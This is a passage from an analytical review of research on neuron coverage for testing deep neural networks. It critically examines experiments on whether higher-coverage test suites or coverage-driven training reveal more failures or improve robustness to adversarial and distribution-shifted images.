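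The newest positive results come from language models. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) inserted sparse autoencoders into Gemma-2 9B and attacked it with text optimised against the original model. The attack success rate was 0.9% with 11 active features and 21.2% with 310, and sparser settings also did better in a Llama model. This is a clear trend, but the attacker had prepared the text for a different network. Tramèr and colleagues warn that even the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so a low success rate says little about an attacker who targets the sparse model directly. (Another paper on language models, *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025), uses "robustness" to mean how well a model copes when researchers set some of its activations to zero, which is a different property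 again.)

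## Experiments that raise the coverage of test inputs

Experiments on whether higher-coverage tests reveal more failures compare test suites on the same network. Suppose a network misclassifies 20 images in a suite of 100 that covers 40% of its neurons, and 30 images in another suite of 100 that covers 60%. The second suite is the better test and, if anything, makes the network look worse, but the network's robustness is the same in both cases.

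If high-coverage suites reliably exposed failures, a network that passed one without errors would deserve more trust than a network that passed a low-coverage suite. But that trust would rest on the absence of errors, so a coverage figure without an error count would not be evidence of robustness. Developers would also still have to retrain the network to fix any failures the tests found. In 2025 Guo and colleagues still listed the link between coverage and the goals of testing as an open challenge.

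### Where adversarial inputs lie

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) gave an early reason to doubt that coverage explains the failures that coverage-guided tools find. Coverage criteria divide a network's possible activations into many small regions and count how many the tests reach. In a preliminary exploration, Li and colleagues found adversarial inputs throughout these regions, while natural inputs were very sparse. They concluded that the failures attributed to high coverage more likely came from the search for adversarial inputs.

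Suppose, for example, that there are a million regions and nearly all of them contain some adversarial inputs. Ten thousand natural images can occupy at most 1% of the regions. A tool that alters images until the network misclassifies them will then usually produce images in unoccupied regions, simply because most regions are unoccupied. Coverage and failures therefore rise together. A search within the occupied regions would also have found adversarial inputs, so it would be a mistake to conclude that reaching new regions exposed the failures. Because occupied regions also tend to contain adversarial inputs, a natural image that the network classifies correctly gives little assurance about the rest of its region.

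This account fits fine-grained criteria better than ordinary neuron coverage. A digit classifier with 268 neurons has only 268 targets to cover, and natural images reach most of them at a low threshold, so natural inputs are not sparse in the same sense. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* also reports that the exploration used only two datasets. Still, the exploration shows that a good experiment has to separate the effect of coverage from the effect of the attack.

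### Adding a coverage term to an attack

Harel-Canada and colleagues tried to do this by adding a coverage objective to two standard attacks and varying its weight. In the Carlini-Wagner version, the attack looks for a change $\delta$ to an image $x$ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

$$\alpha L(h(x+\delta), y) + \|\delta\|_\infty + \lambda \sum_l D(out_l(x+\delta), U)$$

The first term falls as the output of the network $h$ moves away from the correct label $y$, and the second is the largest change to any pixel. The new third term uses $D$ to measure, for each layer $l$ that the attack targets, how far the neurons' outputs are from a uniform distribution $U$, in which every neuron is equally active. The weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of spreading activity relative to causing an error.

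In the four-neuron example, input A produced outputs of 0.9, 0, 0.3 and 0, so the neurons' shares of the total were 3/4, 0, 1/4 and 0. Using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, as Harel-Canada and colleagues did, $D$ is $0.75 \ln 3$, or about 0.82. If all four neurons instead output 0.3, $D$ would be zero and the input would cover 4/4 of the neurons at $t = 0$ instead of 2/4. (At $t = 0.5$, raw coverage would fall from 1/4 to zero.)

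As written, the new term rewards each altered image for activating many neurons (activation density), regardless of which neurons the rest of the suite has already covered. The tool in *DeepXplore* instead targets neurons that earlier tests missed. A method that made each image activate neurons that the others don't could raise coverage just as much and might give different results.

Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images, each with equal numbers from every class before the attack. They varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 100,000, the targeted layers, and the strength of the attack. Eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds gave 64 possible correlations between a suite's neuron coverage and its attack success rate. For the two steering networks, they divided the steering angle into 2-degree intervals and treated these as labels. The table shows some of the more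 revealing cases, with averages over all networks that had a value.

| Network | Attack | $t = 0$ | $t = 0.2$ | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet5 | Projected gradient descent | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.52 | −0.32 |
| FCNet10 | Projected gradient descent | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.10 | 0.14 |
| FCNet10 | Carlini-Wagner | −0.67 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| ResNet56 | Carlini-Wagner | −0.46 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
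| DenseNet121 | Carlini-Wagner | −0.83 | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| DAVE2 | Projected gradient descent | 0.30 | −0.16 | −0.45 | −0.34 |
| Average | Projected gradient descent | 0.10 | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Average | Carlini-Wagner | −0.38 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strongly positive (at least 0.7). Both came from FCNet10 under the Carlini-Wagner attack, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. For the same network and attack, the correlation was −0.67 at a threshold of 0 and near zero at 0.75. Under projected gradient descent, FCNet10's correlation was slightly negative at both 0.2 and 0.5. The average correlations for the two attacks had opposite signs at every threshold.

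The results are good evidence against a dependable positive relationship between coverage and the detection of failures, but they don't establish a negative one. Of the 64 correlations, 33 were negative and 23 positive. (The other eight have no value, probably because the attack success rate hardly varied.) Harel-Canada and colleagues take this to imply that raising coverage is likely to harm the detection of failures. That seems too strong, because most of the correlations are weak, and among those of at least 0.3 in size, ten are negative and nine positive.

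### Competition between coverage and the attack

There is a further problem with the negative correlations. The average attack success rate was 65% when $\lambda$ was zero, and it fell steadily as the coverage term gained weight:

| $\lambda$ | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success rate | 65% | 53% | 51% | 48% | 43% | 38% | 35% |

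An attack optimized for two objectives usually does worse on each than an attack optimized for only one. If activating more neurons exposed five extra failures per suite, but dividing the attack's effort caused it to miss twenty others, suites with higher coverage would contain fewer failures. Coverage would then correlate negatively with the number of failures, even though activating more neurons had helped.

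Differences in attack strength also complicate the comparison. Harel-Canada and colleagues pooled suites in which projected gradient descent could change each pixel by up to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. A larger limit makes the attack succeed more often and probably changes the activations more, which could produce a correlation of either sign. Comparing suites with the same limit and the same $\lambda$ would have been more informative, although coverage might then have varied very little.

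The paper describes its finding as a lack of correlation and adds that neuron coverage may still have uses. The fall from 65% to 35% is arguably its most useful result for building test generators, because real tools combine coverage with a search for errors. This result agrees with the ablation in *DeepXplore*, where adding the coverage term reduced the number of disagreements in all three runs. However, the experiment is biased from the start against coverage as a measure of a test suite's quality.

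As a check, Harel-Canada and colleagues ran a similar analysis on tests from DeepXplore and from DeepTest, a tool that alters driving images to raise coverage. Neither set of tests showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and failures. Many of the generated driving images were completely white but kept their original steering labels. No driver could steer from a white image, so it makes little sense to count errors on these images as failures of the network.

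Their own test suites had a milder version of the same problem. They measured naturalness partly by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of images as represented by another network. In 24 of 32 comparisons, higher coverage went with a greater distance from the original images. A suite could therefore gain both coverage and failures because its images became less recognisable, so even a positive correlation between the two would be hard to interpret.

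### The drift towards the digit 8

A test suite can also reach high coverage while testing a narrower range of behaviour. Harel-Canada and colleagues first measured the coverage of 100 images of each digit at ten thresholds. On average, the digit 8 had the highest coverage and 6 the lowest, so they expected an attack with a coverage term to push images towards what the network classifies as an 8.

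They then took 300 images that Conv2DNet classified correctly, 30 of each digit, and altered them to raise coverage. Coverage at a threshold of 0.2 rose by about 40%, from roughly 0.24 to 0.34. The network classified 45% of the altered images as 8, compared with 10% of the originals. Predictions of 6, 1 and 9, the digits with the lowest initial coverage, were among the rarest.

This mechanism is plausible, and they predicted the favoured digit in advance. However, they tested only one suite on one network, and they don't report the network's predictions for the same attack without the coverage term. Ordinary attacks on digit classifiers may also favour some wrong answers over others, so part of the drift may be unrelated to coverage.

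One of the figures also can't be right. To measure how evenly a suite's predictions are spread, Harel-Canada and colleagues use a score that is 1 when all ten digits are equally common and 0 when every prediction is the same:

$$-\frac{\sum_k p_k \ln p_k}{\ln 10}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of predictions that are digit $k$. The reported score for this suite is 0.26. But if 45% of the predictions are 8, the lowest possible score is 0.30, which occurs when all the other predictions are the same digit. The histogram may well be correct and the score wrong, but the skew is large either way.

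The relationship was less clear across all the suites. Of the 64 correlations between coverage and evenness, only 3 were strong and positive and 21 were negative, so most of the other 40 were weakly or moderately positive. Raising coverage can narrow a suite's predictions, as it did in the digit 8 experiment, but the broader results suggest that it often doesn't.

### Suites drawn from a fixed pool

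*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* avoids the competition between objectives. The researchers drew test suites from a pool of original and adversarial inputs and measured each suite's coverage, instead of generating inputs to raise coverage. They used ten combinations of dataset and network, including some for speech and text.

The first experiment showed why test suites must be equal in size for a fair comparison. On LeNet-5, 5,000 digit images reached a k-multisection coverage of 61.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 65.87%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 68.77%. *DeepGauge* did not include a comparison with added ordinary images. This result suggests that much of the rise *DeepGauge* reported came from doubling the number of images.

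The main experiment used 500 suites of 800 inputs for each network and attack. The share of inputs that the network got wrong varied at random between 0 and 70%, and every suite for a classifier contained all the classes. The experiment measured the rank correlation between that share and neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.5. A second experiment drew each suite from only a tenth of the classes, which for digits means a single digit. Each range in the table covers four attacks.

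| Network and dataset | All classes | A tenth of the classes |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, digits | −0.05 to 0.22 | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| LeNet-5, clothing | 0.08 to 0.40 | 0.77 to 0.86 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | −0.04 to 0.25 | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | −0.11 to 0.12 | 0.38 to 0.63 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | −0.64 to −0.58 | 0.68 to 0.84 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | −0.17 to 0.22 | 0.67 to 0.76 |

When all classes were present, neuron coverage barely helped identify which suite contained more failures, and on VGG-16 suites with higher coverage tended to contain fewer failures. This is stronger evidence than the correlations of Harel-Canada and colleagues, because the way the suites were built did not force a trade-off between coverage and failures.

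The results for a tenth of the classes are completely different. According to the study, this is because misclassified images tend to activate neurons typical of the wrong class, as in the earlier example of an aeroplane mistaken for a cat. Such images raise the coverage of a suite that contains only 3s, but not of one that already contains every digit.

Neuron coverage therefore seems to track the variety of classes in a suite, including classes that appear only in the network's mistakes. A third experiment supports this. The researchers fixed the share of failures at 50% and varied the number of classes, and the correlation between coverage and the number of classes ranged from 0.65 to 1. (They calculated it from the median coverage at ten levels of variety, which removes most of the noise and makes high correlations easier to obtain.)

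The study recommends using neuron coverage to generate tests from a few classes at a time. In a small trial on LeNet-5, a coverage-guided search produced more failures when its 200 starting images came from fewer classes. But the study doesn't describe a matching search that didn't use coverage, so the difference may not be due to coverage. A tester who knows that every image is a 3 can more simply find failures by looking for other answers. Coverage would be more useful if it revealed failures that the tester couldn't spot from the labels, but these experiments don't test whether it does.

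On the two steering networks, the correlation between coverage and failures depended on how the researchers altered the images. For one network, the correlation for neuron coverage was 0.65 when they added patches and −0.76 when they changed the lighting. A tester who doesn't know what kind of failure to expect couldn't tell whether high coverage was a good sign.

Coverage based on the surprise measures did much better, and one version had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 with failures on the first three networks in the table. However, the failures were mostly adversarial. LeNet-5 classifies 98.72% of the original digits correctly, so its pool contained only about 128 natural mistakes. A measure that detects the traces of an attack would score well here even if it were poor at detecting ordinary errors. In a test on ResNet-20, the correlation also weakened as the researchers excluded more of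 the most surprising inputs.

### Measuring spread instead of counting neurons

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* attributes these failures to treating neurons as separate units, like program statements. It argues that a useful criterion should describe how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed. Four of its eight requirements concern this distribution. A criterion should use continuous outputs, capture correlations between neurons, reflect the shape of the distribution and respond to changes in its density. The other four are practical, such as fast computation and having no settings to choose.

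The paper's criterion, NeuraL Coverage (NLC), starts from the covariance of each pair of neurons, which is positive when their outputs rise together and negative when one rises as the other falls. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. For a layer $l$ with $m_l$ neurons, NLC averages the absolute values of all these covariances, then adds up the layers:

$$NLC = \sum_l \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m_l} \sum_{j=1}^{m_l} |\mathrm{cov}(n_i, n_j)|$$

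Neurons 1 and 2 of the running example can serve as a two-neuron layer. On inputs A and B, neuron 1 outputs 0.9 and 0.1, and neuron 2 outputs 0 and 0.6. Their variances are 0.16 and 0.09, and their covariance is −0.12. The layer's NLC is the average of the absolute values of the two variances and the covariance, with the covariance counted twice, which is about 0.12. Repeating both inputs a thousand times would not change the NLC, but adding an input that made both neurons output 5 would increase it greatly.

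To test whether NLC reflects variety, the paper compared the 10,000 original CIFAR-10 test photographs with suites made by adding random noise to only 100 of them. Another comparison used adversarial versions of the photographs. The table shows how much each suite increased coverage on ResNet50 beyond the level reached with the training data.

| Suite | Images | Neuron coverage, $t = 0.75$ | NLC |
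|---|---|---|---|
| Original test photographs | 10,000 | 2.15 points | 1.03 |
| 100 photographs with noise | 10,000 | 2.52 points | 0.05 |
| 100 photographs with more noisy copies | 100,000 | 4.54 points | 0.47 |
| Adversarial test photographs | About 10,000 | 0.41 points | 8.60 |

Neuron coverage was higher for noisy copies of 100 photographs than for 10,000 different photographs. It was lowest for the adversarial images, although nearly all of them made the network fail. NLC gave the opposite order in both cases, and did so on the other two CIFAR-10 networks as well. If suites with more varied images or more failures should score higher, this looks like a serious defect in neuron coverage and a clear improvement in NLC.

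### The 2026 review

Kim and colleagues disagree. Besides the dependence on test order and the dominance of the last layer, they question the formula and how the paper evaluated it.

Their objection to the formula is that adding up absolute covariances discards the structure that the paper wanted to capture. They give two possible covariance matrices for a layer of three neurons:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 4 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

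In the first matrix, neuron 2 varies with each of its neighbours. In the second, neurons 1 and 3 vary together and neuron 2 varies independently. The entries of each matrix add up to 16, so NLC is the same for both. Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant, which reflects the volume that the outputs occupy and is 56 for the first matrix and 48 for the second. They concede that it is slower to compute and doesn't solve NLC's other problems. It would also create a new problem, because a single dead neuron has zero variance and makes the determinant zero for its whole layer. The determinant is also zero whenever the test suite has no more inputs than the layer has neurons.

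They object to the evaluation because nobody has established which suite *should* have the highest coverage. A suite of adversarial images may find many failures while exercising only a narrow part of the network's behaviour, just as one failing test of a program may run very little of its code. On this view, the adversarial images' low neuron coverage is not a defect. The objection is a good one, but it also weakens the original claim. If coverage and the power to reveal failures are different things, there is no reason to assume that raising coverage will reveal more failures.

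Kim and colleagues also looked for counterexamples. They sorted the CIFAR-10 test photographs into 100 clusters by their activations and took one photograph from each. Noisy copies of these 100 photographs had nearly the same average distribution of activations as the full test set, and even noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen photographs came close. They conclude that the noisy suites need not be less diverse than the full set. That conclusion depends heavily on how diversity is defined. Two suites can have the same average activations even when one contains far more distinct situations, and a tester free to choose would surely still prefer 10,000 different photographs to noisy copies of 100.

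The other counterexample concerns images with adversarial changes too weak to alter the network's answer. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* had assumed that 1,000 such images make a worse test than the 10,000 originals because they cause no errors. Kim and colleagues disagreed because such images lie closer to the point where the network changes its answer. They built 101 deliberately flawed versions of a network, imitating mistakes that developers make. The weakly altered images detected 46 of the flaws, and the originals detected 44. This difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, and the altered suite was apparently derived from the whole test set instead of 1,000 images, but the result does show that it isn't safe to assume they are worse.

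Kim and colleagues call the paper's remaining experiment, on generating tests, properly designed, and did not repeat it. Starting from 1,000 test images, a tool repeatedly picked an image, applied a random change such as blurring or rotation, and kept the result if it increased a given coverage measure. It tried up to 50 changes each time. The results below are for ResNet50, with a threshold of 0 for neuron coverage.

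| Guidance | CIFAR-10, failures / images kept | ImageNet, failures / images kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 4,730 / 10,000 | 6,448 / 10,000 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 / 1,817 | 3,309 / 4,157 |
| NLC | 8,716 / 10,000 | 9,975 / 10,000 |

The tool found far fewer failures with neuron coverage than with random changes, probably because coverage at a threshold of 0 soon stops rising and the tool then keeps no more images. The images it did keep with neuron coverage were more likely to be failures, 59% against 47% on CIFAR-10 and 80% against 64% on ImageNet. This is the most favourable result for ordinary coverage in these experiments. The comparison isn't quite fair in either direction, because the random version accepted its first change every time, while the guided versions could reject up to 50 changes but also had to stay within a limit on how much an image could change.

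The search guided by NLC found the most failures by a wide margin, and by the paper's measures its images were also slightly more natural than the random ones. But hidden neurons may have had little to do with this result. The paper's neuron counts must include the output layer, because each of its three image classifiers has exactly 990 more neurons in its ImageNet version, which has 1,000 classes, than in its CIFAR-10 version, which has 10. Kim and colleagues found that the last layer dominates the NLC total, so a search guided by NLC mostly rewards images that give the network unusual class scores, which is close to searching for wrong answers directly. Running the same search without the output layer would show how much the hidden layers contribute.

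## Experiments that train networks for higher coverage

Researchers have trained networks for higher coverage in two ways. Some generate inputs that raise coverage, add them to the training data and retrain the network. Others add a coverage reward to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Either method could show whether raising coverage makes a network more robust, but only if the networks being compared don't differ in other ways.

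### Retraining on coverage-guided tests

Retraining a network to raise its coverage usually also adds training images, most of them altered and often ones the network had misclassified. Suppose a tool produces 10,000 altered images that a network misclassifies. A fair test would retrain one copy of the network on the 2,500 that raise coverage most and another copy on 2,500 picked at random, then attack both. If the two copies were equally robust, any gain over the original network would come from the extra data and not from coverage.

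Yan and colleagues had no such control in their study of coverage and model quality. Each of their ten additions to the training set added 250 images and raised coverage, so either change could have caused an improvement. But for LeNet-1, none of the eleven measures of attack success and attack quality rose or fell consistently as coverage grew. That counts somewhat against the idea that higher coverage improves robustness, since the extra data should have helped too. However, 2,500 images are only about 4% of the digit training set, so any trend may have been too small to see.

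A second experiment compared coverage-guided retraining with adversarial training. The retraining images came from DeepHunter, a tool that blurs, rotates, shifts and otherwise alters images, then uses coverage to select which altered images to keep. The table shows four of the eight networks, with the change from the original network in brackets beside the most important figures.

| Network | Training | Ordinary images | DeepHunter images | Projected gradient descent |
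|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, digits | Coverage-guided | 98.7% | 91.0% (+1.1) | 0% |
| | Adversarial | 97.0% | 90.1% (+0.2) | 30.5% |
| SADL-1, house numbers | Coverage-guided | 94.0% | 83.0% (+6.9) | 0% |
| | Adversarial | 85.8% | 71.3% (−4.8) | 46.6% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Coverage-guided | 75.4% | 60.5% (+1.4) | 0.1% |
| | Adversarial | 86.7% | 57.5% (−1.7) | 36.6% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Coverage-guided | 10.0% | 9.9% (−47.4) | 10.0% |
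| | Adversarial | 87.8% | 55.9% (−1.4) | 40.9% |

Coverage-guided retraining mostly helped against DeepHunter's own kind of alteration but gave almost no protection against projected gradient descent. The exception was VGG-16, whose accuracy under that attack rose by 8.8 percentage points, but only because its retraining failed. The retrained network had 10% accuracy, the same as guessing among ten classes, and an attack can hardly make such a network worse.

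In Yan and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training improved accuracy on coverage-guided inputs for all three digit classifiers, but for none of the five networks for photographs and house numbers. Their statement that it can't improve accuracy on these inputs is therefore true only of those five. LeNet-1, one of the digit classifiers, gained 3.4 points, compared with 2.4 from coverage-guided retraining.

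This experiment also lacks the necessary control. The two methods differ in more than coverage, since only adversarial training keeps updating its attacks. The results show that adversarial training is the better defense against projected gradient descent, but they don't show whether the same number of randomly blurred and rotated images would have worked as well as the coverage-guided ones.

In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) came closer to answering that question. They repeated the study with a larger network, ResNet-56, and a dataset of satellite photographs, and again found that robustness did not rise steadily with coverage. They then altered training images at random and kept those that the network misclassified. In one version of the experiment, they retrained the network using only the misclassified images that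 raised coverage, and in the other, only those that didn't. After each retraining, they generated new images that the retrained network misclassified and repeated the process.

The two versions did not differ significantly on any of eleven measures (p-values from 0.079 to 0.487). This is a much better comparison, because both sets contain failures made with the same alterations. However, Yang and colleagues don't say whether the sets were the same size. Once coverage is nearly full, few images can raise it, so the set that didn't raise coverage was probably larger, and its extra images could have made up for each one being less useful. A p-value of 0.079 is also compatible with a moderate difference, and the paper doesn't report how large the differences were or which version did better.

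Yan and colleagues had suggested that adversarial training did so little against DeepHunter because the tool uses alterations, such as rotation, that gradient-based attacks can't make. To test this, Yang and colleagues ran one version of DeepHunter that only changed brightness, contrast and individual pixels, and another that only moved, stretched, rotated and blurred images. Adversarial training protected no better against the first version than against the second. The size of the changes may matter more. On images of house numbers, the largest change DeepHunter made to a pixel averaged more than twenty times the largest change made by projected gradient descent.

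Pavlitskaya and colleagues made a similar comparison with a network that detects people in photographs of crowds. They trained it on 10,000 photographs and altered 5,000 others, either with natural changes such as blurring and cropping or with an adversarial attack. An altered photograph counted as a bug if the network's average precision (a score that reflects both missed people and false detections) fell to 60% or less of its value on the original. A stricter version set the limit at 30%. Some retraining sets included all the bugs, while others included only those whose coverage was higher than the original photograph's.

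This condition is applied to one image at a time, like the coverage term that Harel-Canada and colleagues added to their attacks. With ordinary neuron coverage, it therefore selects images that activate a larger share of the network's neurons.

| Retraining images | Test images | Gain with coverage condition | Gain without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural changes | Unaltered | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| | Corrupted | 36.7% | 39.3% |
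| | Adversarial | 60.3% | 63.5% |
| Adversarial | Unaltered | 26.4% | 27.2% |
| | Corrupted | 35.9% | 36.4% |
| | Adversarial | 63.5% | 67.2% |

The gains are relative to the original network's precision and are averaged over several coverage measures. The gain was larger without the coverage condition in five of the six comparisons, but this is not good evidence that coverage does harm, because changing the limit from 60% to 30% without that condition raised one gain from 58.3% to 68.6%, a larger difference than any in the table.

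Pavlitskaya and colleagues only partly controlled the amount of data. Every version started from the same number of sampled photographs, but the coverage condition can only discard bugs, so it probably left a smaller retraining set. They don't report the sizes of the sets, and they didn't retrain a network on extra unaltered photographs for comparison. That comparison matters because the original of each naturally altered bug also joined the training set, and a gain of 26% on unaltered photographs suggests that the new scenes themselves helped a good deal.

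They also found that coverage had usually fallen in the retrained networks, even though all three kinds of accuracy had improved. Dong and colleagues likewise found no significant correlation between changes in neuron coverage and changes in robustness after retraining. These results make it hard to argue that retraining works by raising coverage.

### Adding coverage to the training loss

Ordinary neuron coverage, which counts the neurons whose activation crosses a threshold, is awkward to train for. Training adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in it would affect the loss, but a tiny change usually moves no neuron across the threshold, so the count stays the same. Piat and colleagues replaced the count with a smooth measure of how evenly each neuron's activations are spread over its range.

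They take the neuron's sum before the activation function, written $z$, and fix an interval from $l_i$ to $u_i$ for neuron $i$ after setting the network's random starting weights. If $a_i(z)$ is the density of the neuron's values over a batch of inputs, its coverage is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_i = -\frac{1}{u_i - l_i}\int_{l_i}^{u_i} \ln\frac{1/(u_i - l_i)}{a_i(z)}\,dz$$

This is the negative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution. It is zero when the values fill the interval evenly and becomes more negative as parts of the interval empty. To estimate the density from a batch, Piat and colleagues place a small Gaussian curve at each observed value and average the curves. The resulting coverage changes smoothly with the network's weights, so ordinary training methods can increase it. The training loss is the usual prediction error minus $\nu$ times the average coverage, with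 $\nu = 100$ in the reported experiments.

With the interval divided into four equal sections, a neuron with 70% of its values in one section and 10% in each of the others has a coverage of about −0.43. A neuron with 97% in one section and 1% in each of the others has a coverage of about −2.08. Ordinary neuron coverage would count both neurons as covered if any section lies above the threshold. The new measure is closer to k-multisection coverage, but it also depends on how often the inputs reach each section.

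The loss also affects activation density. If the interval is symmetric around zero, a neuron whose values are spread evenly across it is active for half of the inputs. A gain from this loss could therefore come from denser activations rather than from activating neurons that would otherwise stay unused.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for four kinds of training. The attack in the last column is designed only to raise coverage, not to cause errors.

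| Training | Unaltered | Fast gradient sign | Projected gradient descent | Carlini-Wagner | Coverage attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| With random noise | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| With coverage | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| Adversarial | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

Coverage training doubled accuracy under the first two attacks with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered images, and random noise produced no comparable gain. But the gain disappeared under the Carlini-Wagner attack, so at least 14% of the images were classified correctly under projected gradient descent but misclassified under Carlini-Wagner.

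Projected gradient descent follows the gradient that increases the prediction error used in training, while the paper's version of the Carlini-Wagner attack follows one that makes the second most likely class the most likely. The two attacks were almost equally successful on the ordinary network. Coverage training seems to have made the gradient of the prediction error less useful to an attacker without removing the adversarial inputs, which would be gradient masking. Attacks with more steps, several random starting points or no gradients would help confirm this.

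An attacker can choose whichever attack works best, so the lowest accuracy under any attack is a fairer summary. Coverage training raised it from 0.13 to 0.14 on CIFAR-10, from 0.07 to 0.09 on pictures of clothing, and from 0.24 to 0.35 on house numbers. On house numbers, coverage training helped under both attacks, so gradient masking may not explain all of the improvement. With adversarial training, the lowest accuracies were 0.69, 0.74 and 0.82, respectively.

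The paper's projected gradient descent attack also seems to have been weak. On all three datasets, the adversarially trained network did better under it than under the simpler fast gradient sign method. On clothing images, the network's accuracy was even higher under attack (0.91) than on unaltered images (0.86). The paper doesn't give the network's design or the largest change the attacks could make, so its accuracies are hard to compare with those of other studies.

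The results under the coverage attack are stronger evidence against the theory. If using more of each neuron's range prepared a network for unfamiliar activations, coverage training should have helped most against an attack designed to produce them. Instead, accuracy under that attack fell from 0.81 to 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and by 14 to 16 points on the other two datasets. One possible reason is that the loss rewards wide variation in neuron activations, which may make neurons more sensitive to small changes in the image. These results also contradict the paper's statement that coverage training slightly improved every measure of adversarial robustness.

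An experiment by Yan and colleagues casts further doubt on the idea that attacks exploit unused neurons. They modified a gradient-based attack to limit how much it changed coverage, and it still succeeded almost every time on every network they tested. Training the unused neurons would therefore do little to stop an attack like this one.

Piat and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage is "not a relevant metric for quantifying or enhancing the robustness" of networks, but they also call coverage training a useful regulariser (something that stops a network from fitting its training data too closely). Both statements can be true if "enhancing" means providing a defence that can compete with adversarial training. Adding a coverage term to the attacks used in adversarial training lowered accuracy under plain projected gradient descent from 0.71 to 0.34. The term probably made the training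 attacks too weak, since even the ordinary network kept an accuracy of 0.79 under attacks that included it.

The claim about "quantifying" robustness goes beyond the evidence, because the paper reports only accuracies and not how much coverage each trained network had.

### Training for coverage under distribution shift

The results are more favourable when the test images come from a different source from the training images but are not adversarial. Tian, Li and colleagues (*Neuron Coverage-Guided Domain Generalization*, 2021) trained networks on one kind of image and tested them on others. They reason that a neuron that stays inactive throughout training may activate on unfamiliar images and cause errors, so training should activate as many neurons as possible.

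At the start of each pass through the training data, their method lists every neuron as inactive. A neuron leaves the list once its output, scaled within its layer, exceeds a threshold, usually 0.005. The loss rewards higher outputs from the neurons still on the list. This loss is much closer to ordinary neuron coverage than the one Piat and colleagues used, because a neuron counts as covered after one activation anywhere in the training data.

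The low threshold limits the method because nearly all neurons that respond noticeably to any image soon leave the list. If the outputs come after a ReLU, the reward also can't affect a neuron that is completely off, because the slope of ReLU is zero there. The reward would then act mainly on neurons that are barely active.

The method has a second part that has little to do with coverage. It penalises the difference between the loss gradient for a batch of original images and the loss gradient for altered copies of them, which encourages the network to treat an image and its altered copy alike. Tian and colleagues tested each part separately, which makes their ablations more informative than their main results.

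The first row below shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and noise, at the highest severity. The other rows use PACS, a dataset of seven kinds of object shown in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each of these networks was trained on one style and tested on the other three.

| Training images | Neither part | Coverage only | Gradients only | Both |
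|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76.6% | 77.8% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| PACS photographs | 42.5% | 43.6% | 47.3% | 49.0% |
| PACS paintings | 69.9% | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.6% |
| PACS cartoons | 74.5% | 76.3% | 76.0% | 76.4% |
| PACS sketches | 42.8% | 45.6% | 45.4% | 53.1% |

The networks in the "neither" column also trained on altered images, so the table separates the effect of the method from the benefit of extra variety, which can be very large. In another experiment, a network trained on MNIST digits averaged 49.3% on four other digit datasets. Adding copies with light and dark reversed was alone enough to raise this to 69.4%, and the full method raised it to 73.4%.

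On its own, the coverage term improved accuracy in all five rows, by between 1.1 and 3.8 points. This is the best evidence in favour of training for coverage, though the table gives only one figure per setting and doesn't show how much repeated runs would vary. On the corrupted photographs, nearly two-thirds of the gain came from the four kinds of random noise, where accuracy rose by 3.4 points on average. On the other fifteen corruptions, the average gain was about half a point.

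The two parts seem to complement each other most when the network trains on sketches. Accuracy on cartoons was 51.9% with coverage only, 53.4% with gradients only and 65.8% with both. The figures for paintings were 35.8%, 36.8% and 45.6%. On photographs, however, using both was slightly worse than using coverage alone.

### Coverage or general regularisation

Any method that stops a network from relying too heavily on details of its training images might produce gains of this size. To attribute the gains to coverage, one would need to show that an equally strong but different form of regularisation produces smaller ones.

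Tian and colleagues made one such comparison with networks trained on sketches. They replaced the coverage term with an L1 penalty on the same hidden layers, which pushes values towards zero, roughly the opposite of rewarding activation. Average accuracy was 46.1% with the L1 penalty, 42.8% with ordinary training and 53.1% with the full method. They take this as support for coverage.

The strength of this evidence depends on whether the network with the L1 penalty was also trained with the gradient term, which is unclear from the paper. If it was, the comparison was otherwise equal, and training for coverage beat the L1 penalty by seven points. If it wasn't, the L1 result should be compared with the 45.6% for coverage alone, and lowering values worked slightly better than raising them.

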